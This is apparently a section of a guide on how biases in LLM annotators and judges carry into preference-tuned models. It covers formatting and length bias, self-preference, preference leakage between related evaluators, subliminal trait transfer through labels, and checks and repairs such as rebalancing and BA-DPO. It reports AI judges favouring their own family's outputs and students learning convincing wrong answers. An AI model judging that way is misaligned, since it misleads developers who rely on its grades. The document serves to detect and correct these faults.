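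To check that these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance took a more lenient set of verdicts and changed only the twelve. The student refused 5% of the unseen capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. When a judge accepted wrong answers, by contrast, the student memorised each one for its own question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. This is close to the distinction between systematic and random error, where the systematic errors follow the kind of question. Yue and Vance used only reinforcement learning, so DPO may not generalise from so few examples.

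### Close pairs and surface features

On close pairs, a small preference for lists or bold text can decide the label, just as position bias can, and weak annotators are again more affected. Suppose an annotator's log-odds for the better response are $kd$, where $d$ is the quality gap between the responses and $k$ is the annotator's sensitivity to quality. Suppose also that the annotator adds a bonus of 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever response has more formatting. Take a strong annotator with $k=2$, a weak one with $k=0.5$, and pairs in which the better response has less formatting.

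| Response gap | Strong annotator picks the better response | Weak annotator picks the better response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ($d=2$) | 97% | 62% |
| Close ($d=0.2$) | 48% | 40% |

The strong annotator favors the better response in the clear pair despite its bias. In the close pair, both annotators pick the better response less than half the time. The formatting bonus is the same size in both sets of labels, so both students would learn the same preference for formatting, but the strong annotator's student would also learn more about quality.

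Even good models can give Markdown a large bonus. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which has the same title as the earlier paper on position bias, tested five judges on pairs with identical content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all had the bias, but GPT-4o was closer to neutral.

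The evidence on length is more mixed. In spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length bias of 17.3% for language-model judges and 12.9% for people, so people shared most of the judges' bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) tested six judges with a detailed rubric and concluded that the judges could tell informative content from padding. A better rubric costs little, so it makes sense to try one before paying for a better annotator.

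### Which faults a stronger annotator removes

A stronger annotator helps most with mistakes that come from a lack of knowledge. When Yue and Vance used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the student refused none of the former-state capitals. With a majority vote of five weak judges at the same strictness, the two students in the experiment still lost 85% and 95% of the capitals they knew, because the judges were unsure of the same answers.

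Zhou showed larger judges the wrong answers that the 4-billion-parameter student gave before and after it trained on its own verdicts. Extra size helped the judges less against the later answers, which training had made convincing.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the student's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
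| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |

The largest judge still accepted more than three quarters of the wrong answers. Having the judge answer first helped far more than the extra 10 billion parameters. Even a panel that required Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges all to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers. None of these is a frontier model. A frontier model would rarely fail at school mathematics, but it could make the same mistake on problems at the edge of what it can solve.

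An annotator's preferences in style seem to depend little on its strength. Capable judges from several companies preferred Markdown, and Shinoda and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter scorer favoured bold text as often as the smaller ones did. A stronger annotator may still be better overall, but the company shouldn't expect it to fix wordiness or heavy formatting.

Strong annotators can also show self-preference, meaning that they favour their own responses when acting as judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines response style and post-training data as two of the factors behind it. If the company's pool includes responses from the annotator's own model family, the annotator would put too many of them on the chosen side, and the student would drift towards that family's style. The simplest precaution is to choose an annotator from a family that wrote none of the responses.

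### Traits unrelated to the responses

Some contamination is not visible in the preference pairs. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz et al., 2026) found that a judge's preference on a subject could shift a student through labels alone, though the responses had nothing to do with that subject. The judge and student were copies of the same model, and the results varied with the preference tested. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found a similar effect when the student received only the judge's scores.

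Kim and Choi found a shift in 17 of 46 valid settings at a 5% false-discovery rate, and a typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two answers by only several percent. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, though some may have gone undetected. For an ordinary developer, this risk is minor compared with those from length or formatting, but the developer can't rule it out by reading the pairs. The risk is one more reason to choose an annotator from a different family than the student.

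### Preference leakage

Grading the student may not reveal these faults, because an evaluator with the same preferences as the annotator will reward the student for having learned them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *preference leakage*. It occurs when an evaluator related to the model that produced the training data gives the student a higher score than an equally capable, unrelated evaluator would. The evaluator may be that same model, one may have been trained on the other's outputs, or both may belong to the same family.

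In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B to imitate each set. The three large models then acted as evaluators and compared the students in pairs on two sets of test prompts. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that evaluator $j$ gives to the student trained on model $i$'s data, and let $A_{ij}$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The preference leakage score is

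$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right)$$

If each evaluator gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. A score of zero means the evaluators show no net favour to their own students.

For the Mistral students, the leakage score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. Leakage is therefore common but not universal, and it depends a good deal on the choice of evaluators. Li and colleagues used the GPT-4o and Gemini pair in experiments that varied the training method and the relationship between the models.

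| Evaluator's relation to the source of the training data | Training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Imitating its responses | 23.6% |
| Source had learned from the evaluator's outputs | Imitating its responses | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | Imitating its responses | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | Imitating its responses | 2.8% |
| Same model | DPO on its labels | 5.2% |

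The last row is closest to the company's plan, because the large model only labelled pairs there. A score of 5.2% is much smaller than 23.6%, but it still matters when two students are close. In an even match, the related evaluator would report a win rate of about 52.6% and the other evaluator about 47.4%. Many of the differences between annotators in published experiments are no larger than this gap.

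The evaluators did about as well as random guessing at identifying their own students' responses, so their bias did not come from explicitly recognizing those students. However, a small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written a response 82% of the time, so the students did carry traces of their sources. Rewriting the responses to remove their style reduced one pair's score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting reduced it to 9.8%. Smaller students showed more leakage, perhaps because they learn mostly the features that recur in every response.

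The score compares evaluators with each other and not with people, so a high score shows that at least one evaluator is biased but not which one. A developer who uses one model as both annotator and evaluator doesn't get that warning, because there is no second evaluator's grade to compare, and the rise in the student's grade looks like progress.

### Comparing chosen and rejected responses

The company can run its first check as soon as the labels arrive. For each feature, it counts how often the chosen response has more of that feature than the rejected one, and measures the difference. Length, lists, bold text and refusals are the obvious features to start with. The company should count refusals separately for each topic, because a problem with one topic barely shows in the overall rate.

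These counts mean little until the company compares the annotator's choices with people's on the 500 calibration pairs. Ferrara and colleagues prove that labels alone can't distinguish a feature that makes responses better from one that every annotator overvalues. If the annotator picks the longer response 63% of the time and people do so 55% of the time, the 8-point difference is the part to worry about. The company still has to decide whether it wants the student to learn people's own preference for length.

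Even when the check finds no fault in the annotator's labels, the tuned model can still have one, as happened with the 70-billion-parameter scorer, whose labels were nearly even. The check also can't detect faults in features that nobody thought to count.

When it fails, the easiest repair is to rebalance the data. To bring the share of longer chosen responses from 63% down to 55%, the company would drop about 18,000 of the 63,000 pairs in which the longer response won. This removes the average lean but corrects no individual label. BA-DPO changes the loss instead:

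$$-\log \sigma(u + \theta\,\Delta)$$

The term $u$ is the usual DPO term inside the logistic function. $\Delta$ is 1 if only the chosen response has the feature, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. The number $\theta$ starts at zero, and training adjusts it along with the student. A pair gets less weight when the bias can explain its label. The method removed 81% to 95% of the planted name bias and about half of the extra length that DPO learned from real annotators.

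Both repairs work only on features the company specifies, and reducing one can increase another. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiment, a length penalty on the smallest scorer made the student's responses 10% shorter than before tuning, but they contained over 50% more exclamation marks.

### Tuning a small pilot

For the second check, the company can reuse the small student models already suggested for choosing between finalists, measuring the same features in their responses before and after tuning. This catches effects that the label counts can't predict, such as how differently length and formatting changed in the MultiPref experiment. The company should also tune a student on the same pairs with random labels. If that student's responses also get longer, DPO is causing part of the increase, and a new annotator won't fix that part.

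The test prompts need to include false claims, to check whether the tuned model agrees with them, and questions from each important topic. Yue and Vance found that the loss of the capitals did not show in the usual totals, because students trained with random rejections refused just as many questions overall. A topic that makes up 1% of the prompts supplies only five questions in a test of 500, so the company should write extra questions for any topic on which the annotator did badly in calibration.

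A short pilot can miss a habit that develops only over a full training run, and a small student may not behave like one with 8 billion parameters. The measurements are therefore worth repeating on checkpoints saved while the full-size student trains.

If only one annotator's student has the fault, the company can switch to the other annotator. If both students have it, the cause is probably the pairs or a bias the annotators share, and the company should rebalance the data or pay for human labels on the affected topic. For wrong answers that sound right, it should change the prompt so that the annotator answers the question before judging the pair, then relabel those pairs.

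### Grading with an unrelated evaluator and people

The pilot students also need quality grades from an evaluator. It should come from a different provider than the annotator and, if possible, than the models that wrote the responses. A second evaluator, related to the annotator, is a useful addition because a student that scores much higher with it has probably learned preferences that evaluator and the annotator share.

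Unrelated evaluators can still share a bias, as the Markdown results show, and companies rarely disclose which models' outputs they trained on. Grading a second copy of the responses with the formatting removed shows how much of a student's lead depends on formatting. People should also judge a sample, without knowing which student wrote each response. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points, so the sample can reveal a badly inflated score but can't separate two close students. People also favour long answers to some extent, so it helps to report the win rate among pairs of similar length.

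If the model evaluator and the people disagree, the company should trust the people and stop using that evaluator to choose between annotators. Telling the evaluator to avoid the bias is unlikely to help. Li and colleagues measured how much more often an evaluator's mistakes favoured its related student than the other model. The difference was 17.8 points without a warning in the prompt and 18.3 with one. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

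### Relabelling a sample

Finally, the company can have a second annotator from another model family label 2,000 of the training pairs. This would cost about $40 with Claude Opus 5.5 and short verdicts. Patterns in the disagreements matter more than the overall rate of agreement.

Suppose the annotators disagree on 400 pairs, and the first one picked the longer response in 280 of them. If both are equally sensitive to quality, the difference between their length biases is

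$$\log\frac{280}{120} = 0.85$$

in log-odds. The quality of the responses cancels out, as it did in the estimate of position bias. At $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of that size could easily separate a concise student from a wordy one. The company should sort the disagreements by topic and by refusals as well.

This comparison can't reveal a bias that both annotators have to the same degree. Such shared faults are common. In Yue and Vance's experiment, when one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases.

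When the disagreements follow a pattern, people should label about 100 of them to find out which annotator is at fault. If the first annotator is at fault, the company can relabel the affected topic with the second, or the whole dataset if the pattern appears throughout. If people side with each annotator about equally often, the responses in each pair are probably close in quality, and the company can drop those pairs or give them less weight.
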